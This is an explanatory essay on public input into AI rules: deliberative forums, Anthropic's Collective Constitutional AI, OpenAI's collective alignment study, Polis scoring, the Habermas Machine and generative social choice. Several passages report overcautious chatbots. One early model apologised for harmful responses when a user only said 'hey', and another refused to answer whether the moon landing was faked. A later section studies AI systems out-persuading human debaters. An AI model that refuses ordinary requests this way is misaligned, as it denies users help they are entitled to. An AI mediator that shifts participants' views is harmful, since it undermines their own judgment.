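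These forums use Deliberative Polling. Participants answer a survey, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then answer the survey again. They need not agree on recommendations, because the result is the change in their answers. Opinions may also change because of the news, so researchers can survey a control group that does not deliberate:

effect of deliberation = change among participants − change in the control group

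If support for a rule rose from 40% to 60% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group, the discussion would account for 15 points of the participants' 20-point increase.

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used control groups for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss that state's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. Control groups can separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the news, but with only 52 Coloradans, the margin of error on any one percentage for that group is about 14 points either way.

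In November 2025, the lab and several companies held a forum on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists 503 participants from India and the United States, and Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as Meta's partners. The guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that companies will offer agents, and the second is close to market research. Neither covers which agents companies should not build, or who should pay for an agent's mistakes.

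The results are not necessarily biased, since participants can raise such matters themselves and a university ran the discussions. But Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* sums up the forums' recurring theme as openness to many uses of chatbots if people are properly informed, and a company can agree with that without changing much. Rob Sherman of Meta told Stanford CDDRL (2026) that considered public views would help the companies develop their products, but his statement doesn't commit Meta to answering particular findings. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said a 2026 forum would include more companies and cover more subjects.

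### What panels cost and who can act on them

Panels cost more per person than surveys. Paying the 36 jurors of 2019 cost £18,900 including expenses, before the organisers paid for facilitators, witnesses or rooms. The Ada Lovelace Institute replies that payment lets people take part who could not otherwise afford to. It adds that a survey shows what a population thinks, while deliberation shows why people think it and what they advise once they are informed. The cost also looks modest beside the roughly €500,000 that Amsterdam spent on Smart Check, a system that failed. Reconvening an existing panel costs less. The 30 members of the biometrics panel received £130 each in 2022, a total of £3,900, and already knew the subject.

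A sponsor who chooses the question can also limit the answers. The 2019 juries had to assume that more accurate systems are less explainable, and the organisers picked accuracy levels to make the choice clear rather than taking them from real systems. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one, so there is no trade-off. An independent panel of three people checked the materials for bias towards either side, but balanced materials can still rest on a doubtful premise. The Biometrics Council's members wrote their own question, "What is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometrics?", and were much freer to reject uses of the technology.

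That freedom seems to have made their advice harder to adopt. The ICO had asked a narrow question that it was already working on, so it could use the answer, whereas the Biometrics Council's main demands needed action from a government and a parliament that had not asked for them. Broad questions can lead to major changes if the body asking them has the power to act. Flanigan and colleagues cite two assemblies that Ireland's national legislature commissioned, which led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Voters decided both in referendums.

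Few assemblies on AI have had a sponsor like that. In November 2025, two Swiss universities brought together 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland, who made 20 proposals. The universities also surveyed 734 residents. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out the results, but neither university can enact the proposals. In Britain, a report based on a March 2026 stakeholder meeting urged the government to create a permanent assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

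Ireland has come closest to repeating its earlier approach. A parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology as one of 85 proposals in its first interim report, which SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* summarises. The committee repeated the recommendation in its second report. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (9 June 2026), the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, was still calling on the government, which includes his party, to set up the assembly.

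## Public input into the rules of AI chatbots

Most citizens' panels depend on a government to act on their advice, but a company that builds a chatbot writes the rules for its behaviour and can change them without asking a parliament. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people what those rules should be.

### From written principles to a trained model

A developer trains a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices and scores new answers. The developer then trains the language model further to produce answers that score highly.

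Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, replaces some of those human comparisons with a written list of principles called a constitution. If a user asks for a racist joke, for example, the chatbot produces two answers, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle such as "choose the response that least encourages racism". Many such choices train the preference model. The chatbot does not look up the list during conversations, so changing a principle changes the chatbot's behaviour only if the training prompts include cases where the principle matters.

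The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs public consultations on AI, thought written principles were a good starting point for public input, because people can read them and propose their own. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the nonprofit explains that it worked with Anthropic to train a model on a list of principles that the public had drawn up.

### A thousand Americans and their statements

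*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment with 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it.

In early trials, people who knew nothing about the technology submitted confused or irrelevant statements, so the team screened them out. It justified this partly with a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, but the screening criteria were stricter. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. This excluded people who never talked about AI, even if their employer or insurer had started using a chatbot.

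Participants voted on statements in Polis, an online tool that shows people one another's statements and sorts voters into groups by how they vote. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. The team supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, which the team puts at an average of 34 per participant.

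The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and some that training could not implement, which left 275 statements. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, though a citizen could reasonably want that. The team had already chosen its method, so it could accept only demands about how a chatbot answers, not about who may use it or what else it should do.

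### How votes became principles

Polis found two groups of voters, one nearly twice as large as the other. The team ranked the statements by a score designed to stop the larger group from outvoting the smaller:

consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose that two statements have about the same support overall, and group A is twice the size of group B:

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Consensus score |
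|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Statement 2 | 98% | 60% | 85% | 0.59 |

The effective cutoff was 0.723, so statement 1 would have made the list and statement 2 would not. The cutoff resulted from the length of the list, not from a judgment about what level of agreement was fair. The team counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted public statements from the top of the ranking until it also had 95, because a list of similar length was less likely to disrupt the training.

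Under this rule, the smaller of the two groups that Polis found could keep a statement off the list, but it could not get its own favourites on without the larger group's support. Minorities that Polis did not identify had much less protection. A statement that 3% of participants rejected and everyone else supported would still score above 0.9.

The score also removed statements on the hardest questions. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were excluded because the groups didn't agree on them. Half of all the statements had a polarisation score of 0.25 or less, on a scale where 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split, so people agreed on a great deal. But Rahwan wanted society to negotiate tradeoffs, and a procedure that keeps only what both groups like tends to discard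 statements about tradeoffs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address conflicts between principles and left them to the model.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging prevented an idea from gaining weight just because several people had submitted it, but it also hid how popular the idea was. Anthropic says the team debated this and is still not sure it chose correctly.

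### Two lists, two models

About half of the concepts in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic's list borrowed from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public's was mostly original, though one principle echoes Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

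Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds.

| | Public's list | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the better answer. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons. The difference in harmlessness is small. Huang and colleagues call it barely statistically significant, whereas Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

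The clearest difference was in social bias. The team measured this with BBQ, a test that asks questions the given facts do not settle and records whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The model trained on the public's list was less biased on all nine dimensions, with the largest improvements on disability and physical appearance. The team suggests that the public's emphasis on accessibility explains the result for disability. That is plausible but untested, and it would not explain the result for appearance.

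Consulting a representative sample of the public did not make the model's opinions more representative. On survey questions, both models' answers were somewhat closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. The answers of the model trained on the public's list were two to three percentage points further from those of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. But it was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's list refused to answer. Both tendencies fit the public's preference for objectivity.

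These results show that a model trained on a list written by the public can be about as capable as one trained on a company's list. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the public asked. The team used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic calls a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, still said that no one had investigated whether a model follows a specific principle. The participants also had no chance to judge the finished model.

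Anthropic's account also describes how the researchers chose the weight to give the data on harmlessness, which no principle on either list covered. The first versions of both models were so cautious that one answered "hey" by apologizing for its inappropriate and harmful previous responses. The researchers fixed this by giving that data less weight. They had not expected the weighting to matter so much. It determined how cautious the chatbot would be, and the public might well have had views on that.

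### OpenAI asks about single answers

In May 2023 OpenAI launched a programme of grants for experiments in gathering public input on AI. The news site OODA Loop reported that early in 2024 the company set up a Collective Alignment team, which grew out of the programme, to collect public views and build them into its products. OpenAI publishes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, described pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

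OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the largest result so far. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec. Each person looked at five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so that the researchers could see where the two rankings differed.

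People agreed with the program about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Some of the agreement may also reflect the program's earlier training rather than support for the Model Spec. OpenAI had previously trained the program on data about human preferences, and says this probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Having the same program rank the answers without the Model Spec would help show how much of the agreement came from that training.

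Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the rules and tested whether they brought the ranking program closer to the participants' views. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which was slower but caught subtler points, such as the value participants would place on noticing indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants.

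OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted to make an existing permission clearer. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. Both versions prohibit exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

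Many participants wanted chatbots to write political messages tailored to particular audiences, and a large share wanted them to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first request because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and put off the second until it had done more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports both decisions.

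There is a good argument for the first refusal. A participant who sees one tailored leaflet may find it harmless, and she has no reason to imagine a campaign sending a different one to every voter. Jaques similarly complained that the Moral Machine has people judge one case when the designer is setting a policy for all of them. She wanted people to be asked about the policy, which OpenAI could have done. Instead, it weighed the risk in an internal review, alongside its safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way.

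### What a single list leaves out

Participants in Anthropic's experiment mostly agreed with one another, and those in OpenAI's mostly agreed with the company's rules. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found much less agreement when people had to come up with the rules themselves. They analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences the traits it should have and the behaviour they did not want.

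The researchers sorted the answers by the values they mentioned and noted whether each person wanted more or less of each value. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, while fewer than a quarter asked for any one of the other values. Some wanted a chatbot to seem human and others firmly did not. They also disagreed about guardrails, the limits that developers place on what a chatbot will say or do.

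These percentages are approximate, since two people who coded the same answers reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Someone who did not mention fairness may still care about it, and would probably have agreed with a statement about it in Polis. The high consensus in Anthropic's experiment is compatible with the variety in PRISM because people accept many principles they would not have listed themselves. Voting on each principle separately also does not show which ones people care about most.

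People can use the same word to mean different things, which is a harder problem for a shared list. Among those who asked for truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. All of them could vote for "AI should tell the truth", but on a question about vaccines, the person who wants expert opinion and the one who wants unpopular views would expect different answers. A single preference model has to favour one of them or blend the two, and its developer can't tell from the vote which to choose.

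Many respondents also distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and what it should do on request. Asking people to choose between two answers cannot capture this distinction. For example, someone may want a chatbot to swear only when she asks it to, but if she chooses a polite answer over a rude one, her choice shows only that she preferred the polite one that time.

Letting users change the settings deals with part of this disagreement. Under the Model Spec, users can override many defaults, including tone and style, and can even ask to be insulted. People then need to agree only on the defaults and on the limits that nobody can override. Users have the least influence over those limits, since OpenAI says it is less likely to change rules in response to public input if they rank higher in its hierarchy of instructions.

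### Who writes the rules in 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the company revises its rules. Any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is a regular reason for revision, along with problems staff notice, changes in safety policy, and new products. OpenAI says it has made many changes because of public feedback, which includes complaints, published criticism, and organised consultations, but it does not say how many came from the consultations.

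In its post on the experiment, Anthropic said that its commercial chatbot, Claude, relied on a constitution that its employees had curated. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for later steps towards public participation in Constitutional AI and found none beyond the 2023 experiment with Americans. There is even less to report for the other large developers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the published documents for six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. All six aim at helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in some form, but the documents often leave unclear who chose these aims and rarely explain which should prevail when they conflict.

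OpenAI and Anthropic kept the main decisions for themselves, including whether to consult anyone, which public to consult and what to ask. Their researchers chose how to turn the answers into rules, in Anthropic's case with the Collective Intelligence Project. OpenAI decided which proposals to adopt, and Anthropic decided what to do with the experimental model. Neither company had promised to follow the result, so the public input was advisory.

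A company also decides where its rules apply. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, describes a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic acknowledged that its constitution does not govern military deployments, and the limits the company was defending were in a contract. Even if the public had written the whole constitution, it would not have affected this use of the model.

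Outsiders can check some of this work. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published the votes and the code that turned them into a constitution, so anyone can see which principles a different cutoff would have produced. OpenAI published its participants' responses, so researchers can look for popular requests that the company did not adopt.

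## Using AI to help large groups deliberate

If a million people deliberated in groups of five, with one facilitator per group, they would need 200,000 facilitators. The political scientist James Fishkin describes the wider problem as a trilemma between political equality, inclusion and deliberation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with three methods. A national vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but doesn't require anyone to think the issue through. Online forums let many people discuss an issue, but organised interests can dominate them. Deliberative Polls give participants an equal voice and time to think, but are hard to extend to very large groups.

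AI-mediated deliberation is an attempt to ease the trilemma by using software to summarise views, draft common statements or moderate discussion. Polis looks for statements that opposing groups accept. The Habermas Machine writes one statement for the whole group, and generative social choice produces a set of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers.

### How Polis scores agreement

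Polis, the tool Anthropic used for its public constitution, lets people vote on short statements and add their own, but they can't reply to one another.

The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), it fills each blank with the average vote on that statement, then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together. Finally, it divides the people into groups based on the map.

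A statement's score is the consensus score from Anthropic's experiment, the product of the groups' levels of agreement. Polis estimates each level as follows:

agreement in a group = (agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that the added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate when a group has cast few votes. A single vote in favour counts as 67% agreement instead of 100%, and a group that has not voted counts as 50%. Suppose that everyone votes on two statements:

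| | Group 1 (200 people) | Group 2 (50 people) | Total agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 190 | 5 | 195 | 0.11 |
| Statement Y | 120 | 30 | 150 | 0.36 |

Statement X has more supporters, but Y scores over three times as high because a majority of each group accepts it.

Less obviously, multiplying can favor a statement that most of the larger group does not support, as *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows with groups of 70 and 30 people. A statement that 60% of each group supports scores 0.36 without the smoothing. Another statement also has 60 supporters, made up of everyone in the small group and 30 of the 70 people in the large one. It scores 0.43, so Polis ranks it higher. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest level of agreement in any group, and would rank the first statement higher.

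### Which groups, and who shapes them

The ranking also depends on how the software divides people. Suppose statement Z has 110 supporters in the group of 200 and 30 in the group of 50, and the software could equally well split the larger group in half. Y's 120 supporters in that group would then divide 95 to 25 between the halves, and Z's 110 would divide evenly.

| | Score with two groups | Score with three groups |
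|---|---|---|
| Statement Y | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Statement Z | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Y wins with two groups and Z with three, though nobody has changed a vote. Polis looks for between two and five groups and updates them as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different number of groups in 42 of them. The new numbers are not necessarily better, but a report that the public "falls into two camps" may partly reflect the order in which people voted.

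Blair and colleagues suggest scoring each statement across many divisions of the participants instead of one. For each of the other statements, their method splits the participants into those who approve of it and those who do not, then measures how well the statement being scored connects the two sides. It then averages the results. In their experiments, this was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's score. Missing votes are a serious problem for Polis because, in conversations where organisers kept accepting new statements, the median participant voted on only about 15% of those available.

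The software also chooses which statements people see. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* that it favours statements that are new, help to place participants on the map or build consensus. Gelauff worked out from the code that, after ten votes, a statement everyone has accepted gets 121 times the priority of one everyone has rejected, if both separate the groups equally well. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a programming error gave all statements the same priority.

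Organisers have even more direct control. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements and rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted. Polis does not tell participants whether an organiser has accepted their statements.

### Polis in Taiwan and since

Polis became better known after Taiwan's Sunflower protest movement used it in 2014 and 2015. A consultation project called vTaiwan later used it with several other tools to discuss how to regulate Uber. The results informed national policy on ride-hailing, though Polis deserves only part of the credit. Participedia's *Polis* reports that the software's creators made it open source in 2016 in response to requests from Taiwan's government.

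Other governments have since adapted Polis. Gelauff lists a version that Britain's Department for Education ran in 2025 and 2026, one for a Hawai'i state economic recovery project in 2025, and a national system in Finland, which switched to different code for its calculations in 2026. The Dutch province of Zuid-Holland has also used Polis or one of its offshoots. Gelauff studied votes rather than government decisions, so the data cannot show whether any of these consultations changed a policy.

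The median first session lasted about four minutes and included 28 votes, and only about 8.5% of participants are known to have returned for another. Four minutes of voting is a reasonable way to collect people's opinions, but it leaves them little time to reconsider. Gelauff also cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, in which people felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by Polis's summary.

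### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only choose among statements that someone has submitted. Researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, built a system that writes new ones and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who deliberate under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure for a group of about five people:

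1. Each member privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts from each member's paragraph how she would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best drafts. The members then rank these themselves.
5. The members write critiques of the winning statement. The system drafts revised versions, and the group votes again.

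The rule, called Schulze's method, always picks the draft that would beat each of the others in a majority vote, if there is one. It also satisfies independence of clones, which matters when one model writes dozens of similar drafts. Kahng and colleagues' results suggest that it withstands prediction errors less well than the Borda count, because it follows pairwise majorities. The members' own votes can correct some of these errors, but only among the drafts that survived the simulated vote.

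The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, 439 people formed 75 groups of six, and one randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator. The mediators were amateurs, but they had training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members saw the mediator's statement beside the machine's and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

According to the article's summary, outside judges also rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, however, the 155 judges saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, though they found them clearer, more informative and less like one person's opinion.

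### Did the groups agree more?

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement before and after the discussions:

group agreement = share on the larger side − share on the smaller side

In a group of five where everyone takes a side, a 3–2 split scores 20 points for agreement, a 4–1 split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Across three sets of participants, 1,692 people in all, agreement rose by 6 to 9 points. An 8-point rise is equivalent to one member joining the majority in one group out of five. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

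Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. Reading other people's views therefore does not by itself explain the result. But views converged to a similar extent when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind.

The machine's first statements gave minority opinions an average weight of 29%, roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them. After the critiques, this rose to 36%, more than the minority's share of the group. People's own opinions, however, tended to shift toward the majority. Among groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%.

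The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation chose to resemble the British population. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as representative, but only these 200 were. They met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Opinion shifted on five of them:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
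|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other issues. Support for easier asylum went from a minority to a majority, although the participants heard no expert witnesses. An ordinary citizens' assembly would have heard expert evidence first, and its members' opinions might have shifted more, less or in the other direction.

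### Five statements for a hundred people

One statement is a poor summary of a group that remains divided. Sara Fish and colleagues, in *Generative Social Choice*, instead produce a short list that represents different opinions in proportion. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people:

1. A language model writes a statement that some 20 people would all rate as highly as possible.
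2. The software assigns it to the 20 people who would rate it highest and sets them aside.
3. The software repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

Fish and colleagues prove a guarantee called balanced justified representation. When five statements are chosen to represent 100 people, no 20 people can all give some possible statement a certain rating or higher while each rating their assigned statement below that rating. If 60 people favour a law, 40 oppose it, and nobody likes a statement from the other side, the list must contain three statements for the law and two against. A group of 15 with its own opinion is too small to be protected.

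The proof assumes that the language model writes the best possible statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. In a 2025 extension of *Generative Social Choice*, Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia showed that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's mistakes get bigger. Their version can also limit the total number of words. It did better than four other methods on four sets of opinions drawn from drug reviews and a Polis conversation.

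Fish and colleagues tried the original process on abortion, using written answers from 100 Americans to produce five statements. They then matched each statement to 20 people from a new sample of 100 Americans. Of these 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven ratings, and only one gave a rating below "well". The result shows that a short list can describe a divided public accurately, but the method leaves the disagreement in place, so it doesn't determine which abortion law that public should have.

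### Language models in place of citizens

Both systems that write statements rely on a model's guesses about what people would think. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated vote contributed most to the Habermas Machine's popularity with its users, so the accuracy of these guesses matters a lot.

Fish and colleagues tested this on their first 100 participants. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, read a person's detailed answers about abortion and her ratings of four statements, then predicted her rating of a fifth. Its average error was 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the two ratings came from different people rating the same statement, it was correct 83.3% of the time, so it was not just identifying the popular statements.

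A model that wrongly orders one pair in six can still help choose drafts, because people see the drafts and can object. It is much less suitable for replacing a person's vote. These results also come from a favourable case, in which participants had explained their views at length on an issue many Americans have firm opinions about. Predictions would probably be worse for someone who had written two sentences about how regulators should treat biometric data.

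*Habermolt* (2026) nevertheless goes further and has AI representatives deliberate for people, because AI mediators like the Habermas Machine save human mediators' time but still require participants to read, write and return as a discussion develops. But if someone is not following the discussion, a representative bargaining for her can offer at best her hypothetical consent, and she does not hear the other side.

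### Agreement without an exchange of reasons

Members of a Habermas Machine group write to the software and read what it produces, but never talk to one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the critic Volpe that the design rests on a misreading of Habermas, who did not hold that deliberation should aim at consensus. If so, a system designed to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation itself. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

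Tessler and colleagues answer part of this. They point out that people can endorse a statement that sets out a disagreement fairly, and they admit that their method loses body language and the chance to form relationships. Their comparison with people who rated one another's opinions does not settle the matter, because those people did not talk to each other either, and the experiments did not compare the machine with five people in a conversation.

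Maximising agreement can also favour bland statements, much as Anthropic's consensus score filtered out statements about tradeoffs. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) notes that the most widely approved opinions may be less relevant to the issue, and proposes looking for agreement on the parts of the issue that matter most. Organisers could also use the machine's statement to start a discussion, and members could use the time they saved to debate what it leaves out.

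### Could the software tilt the result?

The same models drafted statements for every group in the virtual assembly, so any slant in their drafts could have moved all the groups in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side of their members' opinions shifted more towards agreeing. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.15). This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the test would miss subtler influences, such as which facts a draft emphasises. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a false claim that several members share could end up in their common statement.

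Some influence is unavoidable. Palomo Hernández, another critic whom *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites, argues that the choice of training data, goal and voting rule already expresses a view of what deliberation is for. For example, the builders of an earlier version of the Habermas Machine tried weighting all members equally, and also counting only the most dissatisfied member. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues presented the voting rule as a transparent way to control whose views count, and suggested that designers could use it to amplify minorities. Someone still has to choose the rule, though making it transparent is better than hiding it.

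### When the mediator can out-argue everyone

Newer models make the risk of AI persuasion more serious. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. Its researchers include Christopher Summerfield, who helped build the Habermas Machine. In the first experiment, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how much the human persuaders changed these ratings compared with a neutral chat. It also includes a second experiment, in which debaters returned after coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

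| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems wrote replies of 294 words on average, almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

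Unlike those systems, a mediator is not instructed to persuade. But a model trained to win endorsement can do so either by finding what people already accept or by changing what they accept, and the endorsement score does not distinguish between the two. The Habermas Machine sends each person a few statements of about 126 words and never argues back, which probably limits its influence. A chatbot that discussed the issue with each participant at length would not have this limit. Organisers could reduce the risk by keeping messages short, and could check whether the model is changing people's views by running some groups with a different model and comparing results.

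Outsiders can also try to persuade participants. A company that wanted a favourable verdict on its product could direct persuasive chatbots at them between sessions. This is harder to do to 40 people who meet in a room than to thousands who take part from home.

### What gets cheaper

A question takes about 15 minutes with the Habermas Machine. A million participants would spend 250,000 hours on it, and 200,000 human facilitators would spend another 50,000. Replacing every facilitator with software would save a sixth of the total time. It would save a larger share of the organisers' effort, because they would not have to find and train 200,000 people. Reading thousands of opinions, drafting statements and comparing them would also take much less work.

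These savings are still mostly a forecast. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five people, and only estimated that newer models could read a thousand opinions at once. In 2026 they wrote that relatively little empirical work had been done on how well such tools perform.

Organisers still have to recruit participants, and the software may make that harder. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A panel on AI that used such tools could lose the people whose objections it most needs to hear. Online tools also need a reliable way to tell participants apart. Polis identifies participants by browser cookies, so someone who clears their cookies can vote again as a new person.

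Combining a tool like Polis with a citizens' assembly covers some of these gaps. Austria's national climate assembly met over six weekends in 2022, while more than 5,000 people gave its members input through five Polis conversations. Members of the public could contribute in a few minutes, and the assembly had weeks to consider their input.

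## Checking that systems keep to what was agreed

Once people have agreed on a rule for a system, somebody has to check that the system follows it. Rahwan wants the checkers to judge the system by its behaviour, as we judge people without examining their neurons. His examples of journalism include a study by Latanya Sweeney, who searched the web for names common among African Americans and got adverts suggesting that the person named had an arrest record. Professional auditors could send invented job applications to a matching program and see whether it treats candidates differently for irrelevant reasons. Automated monitors could measure a news filter's bias in real time and raise an alarm if the bias passed a threshold.

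### Auditing a car that passes cyclists

Rahwan suggests testing driverless cars in simulated traffic but does not work through a case. Suppose that road users have agreed that cyclists should suffer at most 25% of the injuries that driverless cars cause to cyclists and passengers. An auditor runs the car's software through millions of simulated journeys and counts the injuries:

| | Passengers injured | Cyclists injured | Cyclists' share |
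|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| Night | 120 | 80 | 40% |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 30% |

The car is five percentage points over the limit. With 400 injuries, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess. With only 40 injuries in the same proportions, the margin would be about 14 points and the auditor could conclude very little. This is a good reason to use simulation, which can produce enough cases without waiting for 400 real injuries.

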